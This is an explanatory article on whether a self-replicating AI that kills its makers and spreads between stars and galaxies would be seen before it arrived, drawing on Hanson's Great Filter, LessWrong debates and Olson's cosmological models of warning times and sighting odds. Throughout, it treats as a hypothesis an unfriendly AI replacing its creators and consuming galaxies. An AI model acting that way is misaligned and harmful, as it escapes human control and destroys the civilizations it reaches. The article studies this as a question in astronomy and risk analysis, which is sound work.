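# Expansion speed of a self-replicating AI and whether its takeover of a galaxy could be seen before it arrived

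## What is the argument, and what do its two sides assume?

The observability argument concerns a disaster in which a civilization on another planet builds artificial intelligence (AI), loses control of it and perishes, and the machines then spread from star to star for matter and energy. Machines working on that scale ought to change how the stars or galaxies they reach look. Astronomers have found no such changes, so disasters of this kind seem to be uncommon.

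Critics answer that an expansion moving almost as fast as light would arrive almost together with the first light from its own beginning. A civilization in its path would see an empty sky until shortly before the machines came, and might not survive their arrival. If so, nearly every living civilization would see an empty sky, whether such expansions were rare or common.

Much of this dispute developed in blog posts and forum comments between 2010 and 2012, and a good deal of it depends on the expansion speed. This is the net speed at which the edge of the machines' territory, called the expansion front, advances, including the time the machines spend stopped to build. It is expressed as a fraction of the speed of light.

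### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why we see no other civilizations when there seem to have been so many chances for them to arise. Our galaxy has billions of stars that are billions of years older than the Sun, so another civilization could have started long before ours.

Self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material at their destination and send them on, make the question harder. Their makers need to launch only one. If each probe builds two more, the thirty-seventh generation numbers over a hundred billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way. The probes don't have to be fast, either. At a hundredth of the speed of light, not counting stops, they would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in ten million years, which is short compared with the ages of the stars. One civilization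 able and willing to do this, at any point in the past few billion years, could have put machines around every star we see.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson reasoned that because the space near us seems dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. He called whatever stops nearly all dead matter from getting that far the Great Filter. He argued that scattered failures among colonies would not explain the silence, because where one colony fails, others can try again. Once an expansion has outgrown any single disaster, such as a supernova, only another expansion of similarly advanced life should stop it. Hanson also expected colonists to use almost all the matter and energy within their economic reach, including that of "backwater" systems like ours.

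The filter is early if it lies before our stage, for instance at the origin of life or of the complex cell, and late if it lies after. A late filter is bad news for us, and in *Beware future filters*, a 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson showed that even a small part of the filter lying ahead of us would greatly reduce our chances. We can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so the chance per star is no better than about 1 in 10^20. That is equivalent to twenty steps, each of which one candidate in ten passes. If only two of those steps lie ahead of us, our own chance of starting a visible expansion is 1 in 100.

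AI looks like a good candidate for one of the late gates, because every advanced civilization might reach it and it might destroy each of them in the same way. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, discusses a paper in which Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, explores the idea that advanced AI would act as a filter that limits the lifetime of any technological civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already listed AI as a candidate in 2008, according to *Great Filter*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

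### Why an expanding AI makes a poor filter

A civilization's death need not end expansion from its planet, which is a problem for this proposal. A nuclear war or an engineered plague leaves a quiet world, but an AI that has replaced its makers could still build probes and might have stronger reasons to send them than its makers had.

Katja Grace seems to have been the first to say so. The EA Forum entry credits her with the point and dates her post, "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters", to 5 November 2010. She had just finished an honours thesis at the Australian National University. Its main result, summarised in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* (Grace, 2010), was that several rival rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers all point to a larger filter ahead of us than we would otherwise expect. This made it more important to work out which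 disasters could be a late filter. Grace also ruled out any disaster that would destroy everyone in the observable universe at once, because we are still here.

Hanson took up both points in the Overcoming Bias post, which credits her although it is dated a day before hers, perhaps because he already knew of the argument or because of different time zones. He went through Bostrom's survey of possible catastrophes and removed those that would leave a mark on the universe. He removed a powerful unfriendly AI because "we'd see the paperclips out there", an allusion to the stock example of an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. He also removed a fast wave of "grey goo", meaning runaway self-copying nanomachines, and a drift of our descendants' values away from ours, because descendants with strange values would still expand. His remaining candidates included engineered pandemics,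 nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian order that stops growth. None of them seemed likely to him beforehand, and he still thought it most probable that nearly all of the filter lies in our past.

The best-known wording of the argument is a parenthetical remark in another of Hanson's posts. Hanson wrote that we must allow a substantial chance of some disaster that takes away our ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources around us, and added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis (2012) quoted the remark in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* and built a full argument on it for readers of LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI, one that far surpasses people in intelligence and has goals that leave no room for human flourishing.) Some later citations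 give the date as 2015, the year of a nearly identical copy on Lewis's website titled *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*.

Lewis observed that an unfriendly AI that spreads through space itself counts as expanding, lasting life. Suppose that the filter lies ahead of us and that such AIs are a major part of it. Then many civilizations have reached our stage, and many of them have produced an expanding AI. We should see those AIs spreading across the universe, or they should already have wiped us out. Neither has happened, so the two suppositions are unlikely to be true together. Lewis argued that the more we believe in a late filter, the less we should believe in a high risk from AI, and vice versa.

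Two claims here need different support. The first follows from a definition. If the filter is whatever keeps dead matter from becoming expanding life, then an AI that expands has passed the filter, whatever it did to its makers and whether or not anyone can see it. One of Lewis's readers objected that unfriendly AI might still be one filter among several, and another replied that this confused a disaster by human standards with an obstacle to colonizing the galaxy. The second claim is empirical. It holds that expanding AIs would be seen, so their absence from the sky is evidence that they are rare. Telescope observations are relevant only to this second claim, which is the observability argument.

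Even the definitional claim depends on how the filter is worded. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, Hanson (2021) described the filter as the obstacles that keep dead matter from becoming a civilization "big and visible on astronomical scales". Under that definition, an AI that spread without visible traces would not have passed the filter. An AI that killed its makers and then did not spread would count as a filter under either wording.

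### The reply from near-light speed

A reader of Lewis's post asked what would follow if such civilizations expanded at the speed of light. The answer depends on our past light cone, which is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. An event 1,000 light-years away is inside the cone if it happened at least 1,000 years ago. If it happened more recently, we can't see it yet with any telescope.

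The commenter defined a second region, the "expansion cone", which contains the places and times that an expansion has reached. Anyone asking the Fermi question must live on a world that has not been consumed for resources, so we must be outside every expansion cone. Light from an expansion travels ahead of the machines, and an observer in the gap between them can see the expansion and still be alive. This gap is wide when the machines are slow, but it shrinks to a thin shell when they travel at nearly the speed of light, so an observer outside the expansion cone probably cannot see the expansion yet.

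The example in the thread was a tiny self-replicating seed launched at 99.9 percent of the speed of light. Light crosses the galaxy in 100,000 years and the seed in about 100,100, so observers on the far side would have a century between the first light and the arrival. At half the speed of light the same crossing would leave them 100,000 years. (Forum members had argued in 2011 over which speeds leave time for a sighting.)

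A near-light-speed expansion is hard to see coming, but its makers might be visible before it starts. The commenter roughly guessed, with our own history as the only case, that a civilization builds a runaway AI less than 200 years after it becomes detectable across interstellar distances. Allowing for the travel time of light, two civilizations would have to pass through that phase within a few centuries of each other for either to notice the other. Over billions of years this would be a rare coincidence. The commenter drew the strong conclusion that every civilization in the universe could go through such a transition, with good or bad results for its members, and we would still see nothing.

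Another reader pointed out that nobody would call giant asteroids harmless just because we have never seen one exterminate us. The reply rests on a selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where certain things have not happened. Lewis had partly recognized this, since he allowed that if takeovers were frequent, we might see nothing because we would be dead. But he counted our survival as a second observation against frequent takeovers, while his critics held that it was no evidence either way, because we had to survive to observe anything at all.

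Some readers immediately objected that the speed the reply required was implausibly close to that of light. This objection is stronger over longer distances, because a seed's lag behind its own light grows in proportion to the distance travelled. The same seed from a source 100 million light-years away would arrive about 100,000 years after its light. Another objection was that speed explains why we see no front approaching, but not why none has arrived during the billions of years in which older stars could have sent one. One reader also argued that if fast expansions were common, they would have filled most of the available space long ago, so few young civilizations would arise as late as ours. The reply's defender admitted that this last point was worrying and that reasoning about observers was confusing.

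### The assumptions on each side

Those who draw a conclusion from the empty sky need all of the following to hold, at least often enough that some cases would be in view:

- An AI that takes over its planet goes on to expand through space.
- The expansion changes stars or galaxies in ways that a distant telescope can detect.
- It is slower than light by a useful margin, so that its light arrives well before its front.
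- Astronomers have looked well enough to notice.

Those who answer that the empty sky tells us little rely on these:

- The expansion front moves at very nearly the speed of light, across whatever distance separates it from its observers.
- The phase in which a civilization is visible before it expands is short.
- We should reason from the fact that we exist, which guarantees that no expansion has yet reached us.

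Speed appears on both lists, and it is the only item on which the two sides directly contradict each other. The doubts about the first two assumptions don't depend on speed. One of Lewis's readers suggested that an AI with modest goals might never leave its planet, and others wondered whether cautious civilizations would expand in hiding. If either idea is right, the observability argument would fail even if every expansion that did occur was slow. The following sections test the assumptions in turn, beginning with how much warning each speed would give.

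## How many years of warning does a given speed leave?

Suppose that machines set out in all directions from a planet D light-years away, and that their work there is visible from the first day. Its light takes D years to reach us. The expansion front, moving at a fraction v of the speed of light, takes D/v years. The warning time W is the difference:

W = D/v − D = D(1/v − 1)

The same result follows from the position of the machines when we first see them. While the light was travelling, the front covered v × D light-years, so only D(1 − v) light-years remain. At 0.9c, the front has covered nine-tenths of the distance when the first light arrives, so observers at the destination would see the whole journey during the last tenth of the travel time.

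The table gives the years of warning if the expansion starts 50,000 light-years away, half the width of the Milky Way, or in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

| Expansion speed | Warning from 50,000 light-years | Warning from Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 4.95 million years | 248 million years |
| 0.1c | 450,000 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 50,000 years | 2.5 million years |
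| 0.9c | 5,600 years | 278,000 years |
| 0.99c | 505 years | 25,300 years |
| 0.999c | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 0.9999c | 5 years | 250 years |

Close to the speed of light, each extra nine in the speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, cuts the warning to about a tenth. An expansion starting in Andromeda, fifty times as far away, would give fifty times as much warning at any given speed.

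### What counts as near light speed

To leave less than W years of warning, a front starting D light-years away must travel faster than D/(D + W) times the speed of light. A century is a reasonable benchmark for W, because astronomers have known that other galaxies exist for only about that long. To leave less than a century of warning, a front must exceed 0.5c from 100 light-years away, 0.91c from 1,000 light-years, 0.998c from 50,000 light-years, 0.99996c from Andromeda, and 0.999999c from 100 million light-years. When W is much smaller than D, the minimum speed is below the speed of light by a fraction of roughly W/D.

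So whether a speed counts as "near light speed" in this dispute depends on the distance. The 0.999c seed from the thread under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* was fast enough for journeys within one galaxy. A critic there answered that some civilizations could be hundreds of millions of years older than ours, and that the edge of a galaxy would probably not stop their machines. If the critic is right, the distances could be hundreds of millions of light-years, and 0.999c is slow enough that the machines would arrive hundreds of thousands of years after the light from their launch.

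### The visibility lag, and signs that come earlier

Machines that have just arrived at a star may not yet have done anything a distant telescope could detect. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) includes this delay in a model of civilizations that spread between galaxies. In the model, fast probes travel outward in a thin wave that nobody could see from far away. At intervals these probes build a second kind of craft, which slows down, copies itself and puts the local matter to use. The change becomes visible across cosmic distances only after this work has gone on for some time, which Olson called the saturation time.

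The saturation time is a visibility lag. If it lasts L years, the first detectable light leaves L years late, while the front keeps moving, so the lag comes straight off the warning:

W = D(1/v − 1) − L

If the lag is the same everywhere, we see change first at the origin. The front reaches places nearer to us later, and although their light has less distance to travel, this never quite makes up for the delay.

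When L exceeds D(1/v − 1), the machines arrive before the first visible sign of them. With a lag of 1,000 years, this happens above 0.98c for an origin 50,000 light-years away and above 0.9996c for Andromeda. The same lag removes all warning from origins within 1,000 light-years at 0.5c, 9,000 at 0.9c and 99,000 at 0.99c. An expansion at 0.99c would therefore arrive without warning from almost anywhere in the Milky Way, while one from Andromeda would still give about 24,000 years of warning.

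The thousand-year lag is only an illustration. The real lag depends on the technology and on what astronomers can notice. If they could recognize a galaxy only after machines had altered all of it, the lag for a galaxy like ours could not be much less than 100,000 years when the expansion starts near one edge, because light takes that long to cross. With that lag, we would get no warning of an expansion from Andromeda at speeds above about 0.96c.

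Olson also pointed out that the visible boundary can move faster than light. Space expands during the lag between the probes' passing and the visible change, which stretches the distance the probes had covered. His formulas give the boundary's speed as the probes' speed, v, multiplied by the factor by which the universe grows during the lag. At 0.9c, the universe has to grow by 11 percent to push the boundary above the speed of light, which takes roughly 1.5 billion years at the present rate. At 0.99c a lag of about 150 million years is enough, and at 0.999c about 15 million. No object travels faster than light, because each place changes on its own schedule after slower-than-light probes have passed. But the boundary reaches a distant observer before its light does, so such an expansion is effectively impossible to watch from a distance.

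Detectable activity before the launch adds to the warning. If the makers of the machines send out detectable signals for P years before the expansion begins, the first signals reach us D(1/v − 1) + P years before the front, regardless of the lag. If P is 200 years, a rough guess from the LessWrong thread, an expansion from 50,000 light-years away at 0.999c would give about 250 years of warning instead of 50. For an expansion from Andromeda at 0.9c, the extra 200 years would hardly matter, since the warning would already be 278,000 years.

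This extra notice is less useful than a true warning. Signals like our own radio broadcasts are much fainter than a rebuilt galaxy, so observers might well miss them at 50,000 light-years. Observers who did detect them would learn that a civilization existed, but not that machines were about to leave it. If the visibility lag were long, they could receive signals for two centuries and then nothing for a long time before the machines arrived.

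### The slow end

A slow expansion leaves a long warning, but a very slow one might have changed too little for anyone to notice. LessWrong users argued about this in November 2011 under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a post that collected objections to the idea that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would soon far surpass us. A user called JoshuaZ offered the lack of visible AIs in space as a further objection, writing that if AI were a major part of the Great Filter, we would see AIs taking control of the space around them at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

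Another user, Douglas_Knight, replied "that's backwards". We can never see an expansion at the speed of light before it arrives, and the slower an expansion is, the easier it is to see. So our failure to see one counts most heavily against slow expansions.

JoshuaZ answered with the example of an AI that spreads at 1 metre per second. This is fast enough to wipe out a planet before its inhabitants can get away, but he estimated that the machines would need around 4,000 years to noticeably affect their own star if it were as far from them as the Sun is from us. (His figures give about 4,600.) He added that they would never reach the next star. The journey would take about 1.3 billion years even if that star were as close as our nearest star is to us. He concluded that there is a "sweet range" of speeds, fast enough for an expansion to become noticeable and slow enough for its light to get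 well ahead of it.

Douglas_Knight thought the example of 1 metre per second was unrealistic, because anything that kept to that speed on a planet, in a solar system and between the stars would be an "artificial stupidity". He also doubted that speeds in the middle of the range were as informative as JoshuaZ thought. He said an expansion at 0.1c could be observed but carried a "heavy anthropic penalty", meaning that the selection effect alone could explain why we see nothing. JoshuaZ argued that if AI were the main filter, we would have to be in an extremely rare position to see no sign of expanding AI, even at 0.1c.

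They could both be right, at different distances. Inside our galaxy, a front moving at 0.1c from 50,000 light-years away gives 450,000 years of warning, less than a twenty-thousandth of the galaxy's ten-billion-year history. Once the front has passed, no planet in its path is left for new observers to arise on, so few civilizations would ever live while it was visible and still approaching. At the same speed, an origin 100 million light-years away gives 900 million years of warning, enough time for whole biospheres to develop while the expansion is in view. The penalty that Douglas_Knight described is therefore heavy for an origin inside our galaxy and much lighter for one at that distance.

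The exchange also confused whether an expansion can be seen with whether it will arrive. As an example of his sweet range, JoshuaZ said that an AI expanding at 0.01c would never reach us in time if it started in another galaxy. This is true of galaxies several hundred million light-years away, but not of Andromeda, which is 250 million years away at that speed. A front also doesn't have to reach us to be visible. Looking for distant galaxies full of machines that will never get here provides unusually good evidence, because those machines remove no observers from our neighbourhood, so if we find none, observer selection can't be the reason.

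Even machines that spread slowly can be seen if they have been at work long enough to change enough of their galaxy. JoshuaZ mentioned that the Helios space probe, then the fastest craft ever launched, reached a little over 0.0002c. A front moving at that speed would cross 100,000 light-years in about 500 million years. If it had started in a distant galaxy two billion years ago, and the light had had time to reach us, we could now be seeing that galaxy completely occupied. Expansion could therefore be visible at speeds far below the "decent fraction of c" that JoshuaZ thought necessary.

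### Origins billions of light-years away

The formula so far assumes that the distance to the origin stays the same during the journey. This is accurate enough inside the Milky Way and for Andromeda, which gravity holds in the same group of galaxies as ours. But over billions of light-years, the expansion of the universe moves the origin and destination farther apart as the machines travel.

Cosmologists use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of the universe. Two galaxies that move apart only because of this expansion stay at the same comoving distance, which equals their actual distance today. The scale factor a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today, so it is 1 today, was smaller in the past and will be larger in the future.

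The astronomer David Kipping applied the idea to self-spreading machines in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), where he wrote the comoving speed of a front as v/a(t). A front that always passes the local galaxies at the same speed makes less comoving progress each year, because the space ahead of it keeps growing. Kipping described this as a drag on expansions slower than light. He noted that Frank Tipler, who argued in 1980 that such machines should have filled most of the universe by now, never included the effect in a formal calculation. The effect also favours early starters, because a year of travel covered twice as much comoving distance when the universe was half its present size as it does today.

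Light follows the same rule with v equal to 1, so if X is the comoving distance that light covers between two dates, the front covers vX. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances*, used this to work out which expansions we could see today, with X as the distance light has covered since the expansion began. The origin must be nearer than X, or its light would not have reached us yet, and farther than vX, or the machines would already be here. For an expansion at 0.5c that began five billion years ago, X is about six billion light-years, so we could see it now if its origin were between about three and six billion light-years away.

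In an expanding universe, the formula D(1/v − 1) gives the comoving distance that light covers between the arrival of the first light and the arrival of the front. If the universe were static, the warning in years would equal this distance in light-years. The actual warning is longer because light covers less comoving distance each year as the universe expands.

The front may also never reach us. Because cosmic expansion is accelerating, light that leaves today can cover only a finite comoving distance, however long it travels. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2017) puts this limit, our event horizon, at about 16.7 billion light-years. A front that we first see today therefore reaches us only if D(1/v − 1) is less than 16.7 billion light-years, so its speed must exceed D/(D + 16.7), with D in billions of light-years. This has the same form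 as the critical speed for a short warning, with the event horizon in place of the century.

The next table applies Olson's cosmological values to a front whose first light arrives today. Warning times are in billions of years and include no visibility lag.

| Distance today (light-years) | 0.9c | 0.5c | 0.3c | 0.1c | Speed needed to arrive at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.11 | 1.04 | 2.5 | 13 | 0.06c |
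| 3 billion | 0.34 | 3.3 | 9.3 | never | 0.15c |
| 8 billion | 0.92 | 11 | never | never | 0.32c |

The correction is small for fast fronts and large for slow ones. For a front that starts a billion light-years away and moves at 0.1c, the static formula gives nine billion years of warning, while the true figure is about 13 billion. The table stops at eight billion light-years because Olson considered a sighting beyond that unlikely, since the light would have left before planets had been around long enough to produce advanced life.

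These limits apply to a front that started long ago and is coming into view now. An expansion starting today eight billion light-years away would have to travel faster than 0.48c to reach us. If it started beyond the event horizon, neither the machines nor their light would ever arrive. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past it. We see them by light that left long ago and will never see them as they are now. An expansion starting in one of those galaxies today therefore supports neither side of the dispute.

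### Stops and detours

A front that travels for hundreds of millions of years in short jumps will be slower than its individual craft, and every year it spends stopped adds a year to the warning. Olson (2015) assumed stops on the order of 1,000 or 10,000 years at each galaxy, between flights lasting millions of years. These stops barely affect an expansion at half the speed of light, but they matter near light speed. Five hundred stops of 1,000 years each would add half a million years, which would double the warning for an expansion that started 500 million light-years away with craft travelling at 0.999c.

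Detours also increase the warning time. In the appendix to his 2017 paper, Olson took 44,215 galaxies from a large computer simulation of the universe and calculated the shortest route to each from a home galaxy, with no jump longer than 60 million light-years. The routes were on average 1.1 percent longer than a straight line. He wanted to show that the expansion can be approximated as a smooth sphere growing at constant speed, and for most purposes it can. But if craft fly such routes at 0.999c, the front advances at only about 0.988c even without stops, and the warning time for a front starting 500 million light-years away rises from half a million years to six million.

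So a front can keep a speed like 0.9999c over such distances only if the machines fly almost straight and rarely stop. They might launch directly from the origin to every galaxy, or copy themselves in flight using gas they scoop up, as Olson's 2014 model allows.

### What a sighting would mean for those who see it

A front that comes into view three billion light-years away and moves at 0.9c gives its observers about 340 million years of warning. In a 2017 paper, Olson examined how such a sighting would affect the observers' own prospects of expanding. In the paper's scenario, a young civilization sees another just beginning to expand and immediately starts expanding too. Both spread at the same speed, and whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, without sharing or fighting.

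The younger civilization is much further behind than it appears to be. If the older one started three billion light-years away and expands at 0.9c, its front has already covered 2.7 billion light-years by the time light from its start arrives. When both expand at the same speed, a higher speed lets the younger civilization reach farther before the event horizon closes off the rest of the universe, but it also gives the older one a bigger head start. Extra speed gains the younger civilization territory up to about 0.75c, beyond which the larger head start outweighs the extra reach and it loses territory.

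The threshold comes from a trade-off that is easiest to see when the rival began close by compared with the event horizon. The volume observers could reach without a rival grows as v³, but the rival leaves them only about (1 − v)/2 of it. The volume they keep is therefore roughly proportional to v³(1 − v), which is greatest at v = 0.75. For a rival three billion light-years away, Olson's volume formula leaves the observers about 35 percent of the volume they could otherwise have had at 0.5c, 16 percent at 0.75c, 6 percent at 0.9c and less than 1 percent at 0.99c. The rival's distance makes surprisingly little difference. Over a wide range of speeds, the volume left by a rival just outside our supercluster is within a factor of two of that left by one eight billion light-years away.

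If both civilizations expand slowly enough, the observers can see the older one, but it will never reach their home. Two civilizations that start three billion light-years apart and expand at less than about 0.08c never meet, although each can eventually see the other. Between that speed and 0.15c, their domains meet, but the older civilization could never have reached the observers' home even if the observers had not expanded.

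Two visible rivals are much worse for a civilization than one. Olson called a civilization trapped if it runs into a rival's territory in every direction before reaching the limit that cosmic expansion sets. With two rivals three billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at expansion speeds above 0.758c. If the rivals are on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold drops to about 0.29c.

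Olson described these as best cases for the observers, because both rivals have only just come into view and there are no others whose light is still on its way. Each result also depends on the observers having seen a rival, which he noted becomes less likely as the expansion speed rises.

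## If expanding civilizations exist, how likely is it that we would see one before it arrived?

Even if an expansion would be visible long before it reached us, we would see one today only if it had started at a suitable distance and time. The chance of this depends on how many expansions there are, so estimating it requires a model of a whole population of them. Olson (2018) reduced such a model to a few short formulas in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*.

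### Random starts and growing spheres

In Olson's model, expanding civilizations start independently of one another, at random places and times. The rate at which they start can change as the universe ages. In one version, the rate is zero until seven billion years after the Big Bang, because planets and life take time to develop, and it peaks at eleven billion years.

Olson assumes that every civilization then spreads in all directions at the same speed, v. Olson argues that the resources needed to go faster must rise steeply and become infinite at some speed below that of light, so any mature civilization that wants as many resources as possible should end up near the same practical limit.

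In Olson's model, each expansion is a growing sphere that fills the galaxies it reaches and is visible from the start. Olson left out any delay before an expansion becomes visible because even a delay of 100 million years would change the speed of the visible boundary by less than 1 percent over nearly the whole period that matters. Leaving it out makes little difference at half the speed of light. But at 0.99c the front trails its light by only about 1 percent of the distance, so a delay that long could hide most of the expansions that are visible in the model.

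If civilizations expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, a share v³ of all the expansions that began in our past light cone would already have reached us, and the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible but not yet here. This is because, if light has covered a comoving distance X since a given date, we could see the expansions that began on that date within X of us, and those that began within vX would already have arrived. A sphere of radius vX has v³ times the volume of a sphere of radius X, and this ratio is the same for every starting date.

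The visible share falls from 99.9 percent at an expansion speed of 0.1c to 87.5 percent at 0.5c, 27 percent at 0.9c and 3 percent at 0.99c. The visible share and the inner region's share are equal at about 0.79c, where 0.79 is the cube root of one half. Since the Milky Way appears untouched, we know that no expansion started in the inner region, which Olson calls the past saturation cone.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pictured each civilization as a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. Observers could see it only during a "tiny cosmic window" after its light arrived and before its machines did. Daniel Varga had proposed the idea in a comment on Aaronson's blog in 2008, two years before the exchange between Grace and Hanson. "Tiny" is fair at 0.99c, but at 0.9c more than a quarter of the origins would still be in view.

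### From the visible share to the chance of a sighting

Let N be the number of expansions we should expect to have started in our past light cone, if we ignore for a moment that none has arrived. When random events happen independently and we expect m of them, the chance that none happens is exp(−m). A place is still unoccupied if no expansion started in its past saturation cone, where we would expect Nv³ of them. If h is the saturated fraction, the share of the universe that expanding civilizations already occupy, the model gives:

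- Unoccupied fraction: 1 − h = exp(−Nv³)
- Expected number visible: N(1 − v³)
- Chance of seeing at least one: 1 − exp(−N(1 − v³))

N is unknown, but the first formula lets us replace it with h:

Chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

| Share of the universe occupied (h) | 0.1c | 0.5c | 0.9c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 7% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 52% | 4% | 0.3% |
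| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% | 23% | 2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 58% | 7% |

If half the universe is occupied, a sighting is almost certain at an expansion speed of 0.5c, unlikely at 0.9c and very unlikely at 0.99c. If a tenth is occupied, the chance is about even at 0.5c and low at much higher speeds. At 0.79c the exponent is 1, so the chance of a sighting equals the fraction of the universe that is occupied.

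Slow expansions are easy to see even when they occupy very little of the universe. In the model, the expected ratio at 0.1c is 999 visible origins for every one whose machines would already be here. We should therefore see about ten expansions when only 1 percent of the universe is occupied. But at 0.9c, machines from about 2.7 origins would already have reached us for every origin that is visible.

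If astronomers could recognize every expansion in view, seeing none would also let them use the formula to limit how much of the universe is likely to be occupied. At an expansion speed of 0.1c, the chance of seeing none falls below 5 percent if more than 0.3 percent of the universe is occupied. For the chance to fall that low, the occupied share would have to exceed 35 percent at 0.5c and 99.9 percent at 0.9c.

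Olson pointed out that this result doesn't depend on when civilizations tend to appear or on the details of cosmic expansion. It would hold for observers like us at any time in the history of the universe. The expected number of visible expansions is less exact, because it counts some that "start" in territory another has already taken. This error doesn't affect the chance of seeing at least one, because if a civilization already holds the place where a visible expansion would have started, that civilization is visible too.

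The assumption that all civilizations expand at the same speed matters more. Olson noted in an earlier paper that a mixture of rare fast expanders and common slow ones could change his conclusions substantially. He also assumed that any expansion in our past light cone would be visible, but acknowledged that some civilizations might hide or use resources in ways that don't show.

### How full could the universe already be?

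The occupied share depends on how often expansions start, and estimates of that rate span many orders of magnitude. The date of our appearance puts an upper limit on the rate. If expansions were very common, they would have filled nearly every galaxy long ago, and almost all other civilizations would have reached our stage before we did.

Olson (2017), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, estimated how many expansions we should expect to see for 81 combinations of expansion speed, how late we arose, and history of life. He assumed that civilizations like ours and expanding civilizations become more or less common together over time, but that civilizations like ours can arise only in unoccupied galaxies. For each speed, he searched for the rate of expansions that would make our arrival time average, one standard deviation late or two standard deviations late.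 The table gives the expected number of visible expansions in his baseline history. The occupied shares follow from his numbers.

| Our arrival among civilizations at our stage | Share occupied | Visible at 0.1c | Visible at 0.5c | Visible at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | about 3% | 35 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| One standard deviation late | about 37% | 450 | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| Two standard deviations late | about 82% | 1,700 | 12 | 0.61 |

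At an expansion speed of 0.9c, the expected number of visible expansions stayed below one in every history tested, including a deliberately extreme one in which frequent galaxy-wide extinctions held back life in the early universe. Any visible expansions would usually be very distant. In the baseline history, if humanity appeared one standard deviation later than average and civilizations expand at 0.5c, we would have to search out to 2.3 billion light-years before expecting to find one.

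The back-of-the-envelope paper replaces the numerical search with a shortcut Olson called the "maximum g-slope" condition, where g is the unoccupied fraction of the universe. He chose the rate of expansions that makes g fall as fast as possible today. g falls slowly if expansions are rare, because few machines are spreading, or if they are very common, because little unoccupied space is left. It falls fastest when Nv³ equals 1, which means expansions occupy about 63 percent of the universe. Under this condition, we would be among the last 7 to 10 percent of civilizations to appear in a galaxy like ours. Olson treated this as roughly the highest plausible rate, though he admitted that the bound isn't very strong.

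The expected number of visible civilizations is then 1/v³ − 1, which is 7 at 0.5c, slightly under 1 at 0.8c, 0.37 at 0.9c and 0.03 at 0.99c. So if civilizations expand at 0.9c, the chance of seeing at least one is only 31 percent, even with almost two-thirds of the universe occupied.

These are upper limits, and the expected number of visible expansions falls in proportion to the rate. At expansion speeds above 0.5c, a rate ten times lower gives an average of less than one visible expansion. Olson estimated the probability that the true rate is within a factor of ten of his upper limit at 0.5c. He got about 0.1 percent when he spread his uncertainty evenly over a thousand orders of magnitude, and between 3 and 10 percent with a second distribution meant to reflect doubt about how many rare conditions intelligent life needs. These percentages reflect our ignorance more than anything about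 the universe, but they led Olson to expect an "extragalactic Fermi paradox", in which we find no civilizations beyond the Milky Way however carefully we look.

This conclusion helps critics of the observability argument mainly at high expansion speeds, because only then would the sky probably look empty even if expansions were common. At low speeds, Olson expects an empty sky mainly because expansions are probably rare, which is what the observability argument is meant to show.

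Expansions could be rare because there are few civilizations or because few of them expand. A later version of the model, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), includes a separate parameter, q, for the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand across the cosmos.

### Grabby aliens

Olson modeled what we would see if expanding civilizations exist. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, used a similar model to argue that such civilizations, which they called "grabby", do exist and are common. By definition, grabby civilizations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they hold and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. A civilization like ours could not arise inside their territory without noticing that it was there.

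The model has three parameters, each fitted to a different observation. The first is a power, n, which comes from the hard-steps model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In that model, evolution has to pass through several steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

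On the few planets that complete all the hard steps, each step takes about as long on average as the habitable time left at the end. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years left for complex life, out of a window of about 5.4 billion, which suggests about four hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses n = 6 as its middle value for large volumes such as galaxies, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

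The second parameter sets how early grabby civilizations begin to appear. The paper fits it by treating our current date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations start, because humanity might start one within ten million years. According to the paper, our date still counts as data even if we never start one, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.

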